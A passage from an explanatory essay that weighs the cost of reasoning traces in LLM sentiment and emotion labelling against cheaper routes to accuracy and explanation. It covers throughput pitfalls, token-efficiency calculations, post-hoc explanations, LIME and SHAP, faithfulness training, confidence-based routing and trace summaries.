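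At these speeds, labelling the 600 GoEmotions comments one at a time takes R1 almost five hours and GPT-4o about 14 minutes. Sending many comments at once could be much faster, but it wouldn't reduce the amount of computation.

R1 and GPT-4o also ran on different companies' servers, which may have strongly affected the ratios. When the Amazon prompt went from 40 to 50 examples, R1's time rose from 8.59 to 26.77 seconds and GPT-4o's from 2.35 to 4.85. The smallest distilled model, which ran on the researchers' own machine, went only from 2.97 to 3.04. Ten more short reviews can't take 18 seconds to process, so either the servers were busy or R1 generated unusually long traces that day.

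Running a model locally doesn't remove every such effect. The 70-billion-parameter distilled model took 89.66 seconds per film review, compared with about 17 to 22 seconds per Amazon review. The film reviews made the prompts much longer, and the model may no longer have fitted in the graphics card's 48 GB of memory.

In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang compare R1 with V3, which has the same number of parameters and runs on the same company's servers. Without examples in the prompt, R1 took 1.1 times as long as V3 on Amazon reviews and 20.9 times as long on film reviews. The ratio of 1.1 is hard to believe unless the servers were slower when V3 ran, because the models are so similar and R1 wrote a trace in addition to the label and short explanation that both produced.

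The thinking-mode comparisons are better evidence, because both modes of each model ran on the same kind of chip. These are the slowdowns for the seven models, with medians worked out from the study's figures:

| Dataset | Median, no examples | Median, best number of examples | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.9 | 4.3 | 1.0 to 12.2 |
| Amazon reviews | 4.4 | 6.1 | 1.8 to 20.0 |
| GoEmotions | 6.5 | 8.3 | 1.4 to 54.4 |

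A typical model took four to eight times as long when it reasoned first. The slowdown was largest with the 27 emotion labels, perhaps because there were more options to reason through, but the study doesn't report trace lengths.

Both ends of the full range, 1.0 and 54.4, come from comparisons where each mode used its own best number of examples. Those numbers can differ, so one prompt may have been much longer than the other. Granite 8B, for example, was 3.2 times slower on film reviews when reasoning with no examples, but no slower when each mode used its best number. With no examples in either prompt, the ratios range from 1.8 to 25.7. All ratios above 11.5, in either kind of comparison, came from Magistral.

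Even these ratios understate how much reasoning slows the model compared with direct classification. The prompt asks for a brief explanation in both modes, so the model writes one after the label even with thinking off. At the invented speeds from earlier, the trace takes seven times as long as the label with an explanation (8.5 seconds against 1.2), but 24 times as long as the label alone (8.5 against 0.35). If the prompt had asked for only a one-word label, the slowdowns would probably have been much larger.

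The ratios are similar for other easy tasks. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) reports that thinking models take five to twenty times longer on simple queries such as "7+2". On first-grade arithmetic problems, Qwen3-235B wrote an average of 47 words with thinking off and 320 with it on, and its accuracy rose from 97.4% to 100%.

On harder school problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5%, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that 80% of the extra computation brought no measurable gain. Most of it went to questions the model could already answer. The share that brings no gain must be even higher on ordinary reviews. On SST-2, about 19 in 20 of GPT-5.2's traces are for sentences it labels correctly without reasoning.

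Neither of Huang and Wang's studies reports electricity use, but their thinking-mode times allow a rough estimate, because a single chip drawing steady power uses about four times the energy if it runs for four times as long. The times for R1 and GPT-4o can't be used this way because they include waiting for servers shared with other customers.

### Why throughput misleads

Huang and Wang also report throughput, and it makes R1 look far slower than the times do. On film reviews they give GPT-4o 5,350 tokens per second and R1 only 143, a ratio of 37, although GPT-4o finished each review just 7.6 times faster. They define throughput as

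$$\text{throughput} = \frac{\text{input tokens} + \text{output tokens}}{\text{total time}}$$

Throughput here counts the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. GPT-4o's prompt had 40 example reviews and R1's had five. Multiplying throughput by seconds gives about 14,100 tokens per film review for GPT-4o and 2,900 for R1. Quickly reading thousands of extra example tokens therefore raised GPT-4o's throughput.

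Throughput can rise even when a model takes longer to label each review. On Amazon reviews, R1's throughput rose from 27 tokens per second with no examples to 334 with forty, while its time per review rose from 7.83 to 8.59 seconds.

There is a further problem with the Amazon figures. Huang and Wang write that R1's output count includes the whole trace, and they use the 820 tokens of the SanDisk reply to illustrate this. If so, R1's total per review should be hundreds of tokens higher than GPT-4o's. These are the totals implied by throughput times seconds:

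| Examples in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | Distilled R1, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 211 | 209 | 210 |
| 30 | 2,252 | 2,251 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 3,587 | 3,574 | 3,569 |

Two of the three models wrote reasoning traces and GPT-4o didn't, so they can't all have written the same amount. The token count must cover only text that was the same for all three, presumably the prompt. R1's reasoning tokens seem to be missing, contrary to the article's description. If R1's replies averaged 820 tokens, its throughput with no examples was closer to 130 tokens per second than to the reported 27.

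The GoEmotions figures don't show this problem. With ten examples in each prompt, the same multiplication gives about 1,380 tokens per comment for R1 and 610 for GPT-4o. The difference of roughly 770 tokens is about what a trace would add, so the researchers seem to have counted the reasoning there. It also suggests that the SanDisk reply was not unusually long, though the comparison is approximate because the two models split text into tokens differently.

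### What an extra correct label costs

Guo and colleagues set out to measure whether the extra tokens are worth it. If $T$ is the number of tokens a method uses over the whole test set, and $F_0$ and $T_0$ are the F1 score and token count for direct classification, their two measures are

$$\text{absolute efficiency} = \frac{F}{T}, \qquad \text{marginal efficiency} = \frac{F - F_0}{T - T_0}$$

Direct classification had the highest absolute efficiency for all five large models on all five datasets, and in 18 of 20 cases for the small models. Guo and colleagues conclude that it is generally the most cost-effective choice. But on an easy task, direct classification is almost certain to score highest on this measure. F1 can't exceed 100%, so if direct classification scores 94%, even an error-free method would have to use less than 6.4% more tokens to be more efficient, and a reasoning trace of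 two short sentences would exceed that limit.

Marginal efficiency, the improvement per extra token, is closer to what a buyer wants to know. But a negative score can mean either that a method lowered F1 and used more tokens or that it raised F1 and used fewer. On SST-2, Qwen3-8B scored −17.17 with a prompt called bagging of cues, which collects several pieces of reasoning and combines their verdicts, even though the prompt improved F1 by about 0.9 points with roughly a third fewer tokens. Guo and colleagues mark such cases with a symbol, but a reader who looks only at the number would mistake this one for a failure.

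The scaling is confusing too. The formula in the paper multiplies marginal efficiency by a thousand, but the results are multiplied by a hundred million. Anyone who used the formula's scale to work back to token counts would be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Absolute efficiency is easier to work with, because its results are simply multiplied by a million. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.9402 on SST-2 and an absolute efficiency of 18.27 when it answered directly, so it used

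$$T_0 = \frac{0.9402}{18.27 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 51{,}500 \text{ tokens}$$

for 872 sentences, or about 59 per sentence. The same calculation for a long trace gives 461 per sentence. Accuracy went from 93.99% to 94.90%, which is about eight more correct labels. Each of those cost some 44,000 extra tokens, because the model also wrote traces for the other 864 sentences.

These are the results of the same calculation for several models. The fourth column gives the net change in correct labels, out of 872 sentences for SST-2 and 784 tweets for irony.

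| Model and task | Tokens per text, direct | Tokens per text, long trace | More correct labels | Extra tokens for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, SST-2 | 59 | 461 | 8 | 44,000 |
| GPT-5.2, SST-2 | 127 | 296 | 10 | 15,000 |
| Qwen3-Max, SST-2 | 42 | 75 | 6 | 5,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, SST-2 | 375 | 596 | 2 | over 100,000 |
| Kimi-K2, SST-2 | 10 | 501 | 7 fewer | no gain |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, irony | 58 | 907 | 52 | 13,000 |
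| GPT-5.2, irony | 93 | 390 | 12 | 19,000 |
| Kimi-K2, irony | 12 | 704 | 66 | 8,300 |

The SST-2 figures in the last column could easily change because they depend on a handful of sentences. If Gemini had mislabelled two more sentences after producing a trace, it would have shown no gain. The irony gains for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 are large enough to trust.

The token counts are not fully comparable between models. Guo and colleagues say they count the prompt as well as the reply, but SST-2 sentences average about 20 words, so Kimi-K2's 10 tokens can't include the prompt. This makes Kimi-K2 a poor baseline for judging whether other models reasoned without being asked. Gemini's 375 tokens are still far more than a short prompt and a label would need. GPT-5.2's 127 tokens could be mostly prompt, so they are much weaker evidence of hidden reasoning.

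Qwen3-Max seems to benefit from reasoning with little extra compute because its "long" traces were short. It used only about 32 more tokens per sentence than when it answered directly, enough for a sentence or two of reasoning. Its irony score fell under the same prompt, but that may be weak evidence of how long reasoning would have affected it.

The study also capped long traces at 2,048 tokens and other methods at 512 tokens per call. A model that normally writes longer traces would therefore need more compute in ordinary use than it did in the study.

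More elaborate reasoning methods use far more tokens. On SST-2, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 230 tokens per sentence with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and got one more label right than with direct classification. With a majority vote over several traces, it used about 1,260 tokens per sentence and got 12 more right, which works out to roughly 87,000 extra tokens for each additional correct label. With a tree search, it used about 3,800 tokens per sentence and got 89 fewer right.

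DeepSeek-V3.2 generated almost twice as many tokens for an ironic tweet as for a film sentence, even though the tweets are shorter. But each additional correct label took about 13,000 tokens for irony, compared with 44,000 for film, because reasoning corrected many more of the irony labels. At V4 Pro's off-peak output price, those tokens would cost under three cents for irony and about nine cents for film. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, they would cost about 51 cents and $1.77.

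## Can a useful explanation be had for less?

Someone who wants to know why a review got its label doesn't have to buy a trace for every review. The model can add a sentence after the label, or name the words that mattered. An auditor can find those words by altering the review. Or the model can reason about only the reviews it is unsure of. These are rough costs for a million reviews at DeepSeek V4 Pro's off-peak prices, with the same 200-token prompts and reply lengths as in the earlier bills:

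| What the user gets | Cost | What is known about its faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | $142 | There is nothing to test |
| Label and the word the model says mattered most | $160 | Poor in small models, but training improves it |
| Label, then a short explanation | $310 | It can't have produced the label, and its argument is hard to test |
| Label for every review, trace for one in ten | $318 | The same as for any trace, but most reviews have none |
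| Trace, label and explanation | $1,756 | The trace can shape the label, but seldom seems to on easy reviews |
| The same, plus a summary of the trace | $2,400 | It depends on both the trace and the summarizer |
| Word scores from one altered copy per word (100 words) | $14,000 | They measure the model's behavior, one word at a time |
| Word scores from 5,000 altered copies | $710,000 | They measure the model's behavior, with some approximation |

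### A short explanation after the label

In the examples that Vamvourellis and Mehta print from their tests on financial news, GPT-4.1 used 7 tokens for a label and 36 to 42 for a label followed by an explanation. Since the label comes first, the explanation ought to leave accuracy alone. These are the F1 scores (%):

| Annotators who agreed | GPT-4.1: direct | Label first | GPT-4o: direct | Label first | o3-mini: direct | Label first |
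|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–65% | 55.2 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 56.0 | 50.4 | 54.2 |
| 66–74% | 65.8 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 61.5 | 63.6 |
| 75–99% | 73.4 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 64.8 | 68.4 |
| 100% | 89.0 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 86.5 | 79.7 | 82.5 |

On sentences where all the annotators agreed, GPT-4.1 scored 89.0% when it gave only a label, 83.0% when it explained the label afterwards, and 77.6% when it wrote a short trace first. So explaining afterwards lowered its accuracy about half as much as writing the trace did. GPT-4o lost less accuracy, though in two of the four groups it scored slightly higher with a long trace than when it explained its label afterwards.

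Asking a model to explain its label afterwards can lower the label's score, even though the explanation comes too late to affect the label. The model reads the request before it writes the label, so a prompt with the request can produce a different label from a prompt without it. When GPT-4o had to label the airline sentence and then explain the label, it answered "negative" instead of "positive".

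Asking for reasons may favor labels that are easy to argue for, since it is hard to write two sentences about why a routine fact is neutral. But the prompts also differ in other ways. For example, the direct prompt defines "YES" as good for the stock price in the short term, while the label-first prompt defines it only as good news. Also, o3-mini's scores rose by 2 to 4 points, which shouldn't happen if asking for an explanation were harmful in itself, though its replies follow hidden reasoning in both cases. The study's breakdown of GPT-4.1's errors doesn't help either, because it implies an overall F1 of about 77.6% for label-first replies, which is slightly above direct classification and contradicts the table. A cleaner test would add one sentence asking for an explanation to the direct prompt and change nothing else.

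A developer can avoid the problem by having the model label the review with the plain prompt, then asking why in a second message. The label is already fixed when the model explains it, and the developer needs to send the second message only for reviews that someone opens. If people open 1,000 of a million reviews, the explanations cost about 30 cents at V4 Pro's prices. Generating a trace later is less convenient, because it may end in a different label from the one it was supposed to explain.

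### Finding the words that mattered

An even shorter explanation is a list of important words. The model can supply one with a few extra tokens, but it may just pick the words a person would pick. On film-review excerpts, Randl and colleagues found that the phrases models chose sometimes matched the ones people had marked, but didn't correlate with importance scores computed from inside the network. They suggest that such an explanation is simply the most probable one given the model's training data. But when they masked words and checked the label, the internal scores weren't clearly more faithful than the models' choices.

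Perturbation methods don't ask the model anything about itself. They alter the review many times and record what happens to the label. LIME, the best-known of them, makes copies with random words missing, has the model classify each one, and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$f(z) \approx \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \beta_j z_j$$

Here $m$ is the number of words in the review, $z_j$ is 1 if word $j$ is still in the copy and 0 if it isn't, and $f(z)$ is the probability the model gives to the original label. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original. Each $\beta_j$ is the score for word $j$. If a model only detects "died", that word would get a large score and "battery" a score near zero, even if the model's own explanation sounded sensible.

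SHAP uses an idea from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. It scores a word by how much the probability changes when that word joins a set $S$ of the other words, averaged over every possible set:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The battery review has 11 words, so an exact calculation needs $2^{11}$, or 2,048, versions of it. Each additional word doubles that number, so for longer reviews the software uses only a sample of the versions.

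LIME's software makes 5,000 copies of a review by default. Labeling them all at V4 Pro's price for a bare label costs 71 cents, about 400 times the cost of a trace. An auditor with fifty disputed reviews would pay about $35, which is little compared with the cost of the auditor's time. A million reviews would cost $710,000, which is too much for routine use.

Both methods also work best with probabilities, which aren't always available. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) got no usable token probabilities from any of the 19 language models they accessed through a commercial service. If the auditor can see only labels, nearly every copy of an easy review may get the same label, which leaves LIME very little to fit.

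It is also unclear how much better these methods are. Randl and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Shiyuan Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score the importance of each word in 100 film-review sentences. Those scores often differed from LIME's and from scores based on deleting words, which also often differed from each other, and none of the three was clearly more faithful. Randl and colleagues recommend counterfactuals as an alternative to LIME and SHAP, but they did not test LIME or SHAP.

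A cheaper version masks one word at a time. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, score each word $w$ by

$$I(w) = p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x) - p_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's label and $x_{-w}$ is the text with that word masked. A 100-word review needs 101 runs, which cost about as much as eight traces. The weakness is the same as when testers delete one step of a trace at a time. If "died" and "within a week" would each be enough for a negative label, both look unimportant.

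### Training a model to name the right word

Doi and colleagues used these scores to train two small models, Tulu-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They took about 50,000 examples from Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled positive or negative, and found the highest-scoring word in each. They then trained each model to give that word when asked what had decided the tweet's label. They trained other versions of the models to return the tweet with that word redacted, or replaced so that the label would flip.

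The test was whether the label changed when the researchers edited the tweet as the explanation indicated. These are the percentages of explanations that passed:

| Model | Naming the word | Redacting it | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 12.0 | 10.2 | 17.3 |
| 7B, after | 30.0 | 27.1 | 24.1 |
| 13B, before training | 14.0 | 11.0 | 30.3 |
| 13B, after | 25.5 | 20.4 | 59.5 |

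A pass rate of 30% is fairly close to the maximum for explanations of this kind. With two labels, if masking any single word would flip the label, masking the highest-scoring word will. In a sample of 1,000 training tweets, masking that word flipped only 34.2% of the 7B model's labels and 30.4% of the 13B model's, so no explanation of this kind could have passed more often on those tweets. The comparison is approximate because the trained models' pass rates come from different tweets. Models trained on the correct labels instead of explanations didn't improve, so ordinary practice at the task doesn't explain the gain.

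The gain carried over to other styles of explanation. The 13B model trained only to name words also became better at redacting and rewriting tweets, even though those replies look quite different. The gain carried over less consistently to longer explanations. When the models had no word limit, only those trained to name words were consistently better at each length from one to five words. They were also the only ones that reliably improved on tasks they hadn't trained on. After training on sentiment, the 13B model gained 7.2 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another and 4.4 on news topics.

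Training also changed the labels. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, and the models trained to name words became 7 to 8 points more accurate on sentiment. But the same training on news topics cut accuracy from 75.0% to 53.2% for the 7B model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the 13B model. A developer would have to check both the labels and the explanations after training.

The training takes only 8 to 13 hours on one graphics chip, plus 21 to 30 hours to prepare the data, but it requires a model whose weights and original training data are available. An explanation it produces, such as "hate", is useful for catching a model that just detects the word "died", but can't show why a complaint outweighs some praise. Doi and colleagues consider it inherently difficult to build similar training data for traces, because each step would have to influence the later steps as well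 as the label.

### Reasoning about only some reviews

With a model whose thinking mode can be turned off, a developer can get direct labels for everything and then turn thinking on for the doubtful cases. If $c_d$ is the cost of a direct label, $c_r$ the cost of a reply with a trace, and $r$ the share of reviews that get one, the average cost per review is

$$\bar{c} = c_d + r\,c_r$$

If 10% of a million reviews go on to the second stage, using V4 Pro costs $142 + 0.1 × $1,756, or about $318. That is 18% of the cost of reasoning about every review, and almost exactly the cost of a short explanation for every review. Routing is cheaper than reasoning about every review as long as fewer than about 92% of them go on to the second stage.

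Extra accuracy could also take far fewer tokens. In tests by Guo and colleagues on SST-2, DeepSeek-V3.2 used about 44,000 extra tokens for each of the eight additional labels it got right. If only the right 10% of the sentences had gone to the reasoning stage, those eight labels would have taken about 5,000 tokens each.

Picking the right 10% is the hard part. Most systems use the model's confidence. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025), which detects sexism in text, sends an item to a reasoning stage if the top label's probability is low and its lead over the runner-up is narrow. With two labels these measures are equivalent, since a top probability of 0.6 always means a lead of 0.2. With 27 emotions they can differ. If disappointment has a probability of 0.40, its lead is narrow when sadness has 0.38 but wide when no other label has more than 0.05.

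*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of routing within a single model on seven sets of questions, from common sense to maths. Routing kept accuracy about the same while avoiding 25% to 30% of the traces, a modest saving. The best confidence signal varied by model. For gpt-oss-20b it was the gap between the two most likely tokens, and for Qwen3-32B it was the probability the model gave that its own answer was true. For Qwen3-8B, no signal consistently beat choosing at random which questions to reason about.

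Ordinary reviews should allow larger savings in compute, because direct labels are right much more often. Huang and Wang leave for future work the option of reasoning only about ambiguous texts, so the nearest evidence comes from related labels and from systems that pass hard texts to a different model.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested a two-stage system on tasks that include labelling emotion, humor and politeness. The first stage was Jev, a "decision model" released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each allowed label and writes no text. On its own, Jev was much less accurate than the best language models, with an F1 of 48.4% on emotions compared with 61.9% for Claude Opus 5. But when the texts it labelled with low confidence were sent to Gemini 3.8 Flash, median accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, at 56% of the cost of Gemini alone. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as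 the second stage, the combination beat Haiku alone, 63.9% to 62.2%, at 27% of the cost.

Jev's confidence scores were far too high on one task, rating empathy in conversations between people offering each other support. It gave scores of at least 90% to its labels for 78% of the texts, but only 38% of those labels were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the confidence scores on a small labelled sample for every new kind of label.

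*JevCascade* (Li and Chen, 2026) gives similar advice. On news topics, passing uncertain items from a small decision model to larger ones matched the largest model's accuracy with about a tenth of the computation. But in another family of decision models, using confidence to choose which items to pass on didn't always beat choosing at random. The paper's formula for computation also seems to leave out the first attempt at items that go on to the larger model, but this makes little difference when few items are passed on. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of scoring students' work, one small model was so underconfident that 47% of the decisions went to the larger model, while another's confidence was nearly useless for routing. *GCUL* (2026) argues that confidence in each text separately is a poor guide to which emotional texts are ambiguous, and trains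 the classifier with an extra class for uncertain texts.

Even a good measure of uncertainty may pick the wrong reviews. Li and Chen point out that the items a model is unsure about aren't necessarily the ones a larger model would get right, and the same is surely true of reasoning. Reasoning first didn't help on the financial sentences that annotators disagreed about. A developer should therefore test whether traces improve the labels of the reviews the router selects, not just whether those reviews are hard.

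Routing provides traces for the doubtful reviews, which are probably the ones readers most want explained. But a confident mistake gets only a label, and nothing in the output would prompt anyone to check it.

### Cutting the trace short

A length limit is the simplest way to save tokens, but it can make a model much less accurate. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), where the trace and the answer shared one limit, a reasoning model got 18.0% of questions right with 256 tokens and 56.9% with 512. At the lower limit, almost every run used all its tokens, so the model often can't have reached an answer. The questions weren't about sentiment, and reviews need fewer tokens, but a developer should still reserve some for the label.

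Training the model to write less is safer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotion-o1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short and long traces from DeepSeek-R1, then rewarded it for correct labels, suitable length and little repetition. For the line "Let's get that ball and really move, hey, hey, ho, ho", an ordinary trace took 678 tokens to reach "positive". Emotion-o1's trace took 62 and cited the absence of negative or neutral cues. Its sentiment traces were on average 54% shorter than R1's and 73% shorter than those of OpenAI's o1. Cutting a trace like the SanDisk one by 54% would reduce the cost of running V4 Pro on a million reviews from $1,756 to about $975.

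F1 on sentiment also rose by 10% over the untrained Llama model, but the training included about 30,000 labelled examples, so the gain may not come from the traces. The target length is set for each task rather than each text, so the model learns to reason less about sentiment than about sarcasm, but it gets no particular reward for reasoning longer about a mixed review than about a simple one.

A short trace is easier to read, but it may not be more faithful, and the way Emotion-o1 was trained gives reason to doubt that it is. Song and colleagues included the correct label in the prompt they used to collect R1's traces, so Emotion-o1 learned from arguments for an answer that R1 had already been given. None of the rewards measures whether the label depends on the trace.

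### Summaries of traces

Summarizing a trace saves reading time but adds to the total cost, because the model still has to write the whole trace first. If V4 Pro reads its own 730-token trace and writes a 90-token summary, that costs about $660 per million reviews on top of the $1,756. A developer who stores the traces can avoid most of this extra cost by summarizing only the ones that people open.

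Readers in the Bhambri study much preferred summaries to raw traces, but another model chooses what a summary includes. If it leaves out a detail, such as R1's comparison of the SanDisk review with a labelled example, an auditor who has the full trace can still find it. With the commercial models that return only summaries, the auditor can't tell whether the model never mentioned the example or the summarizer dropped it.
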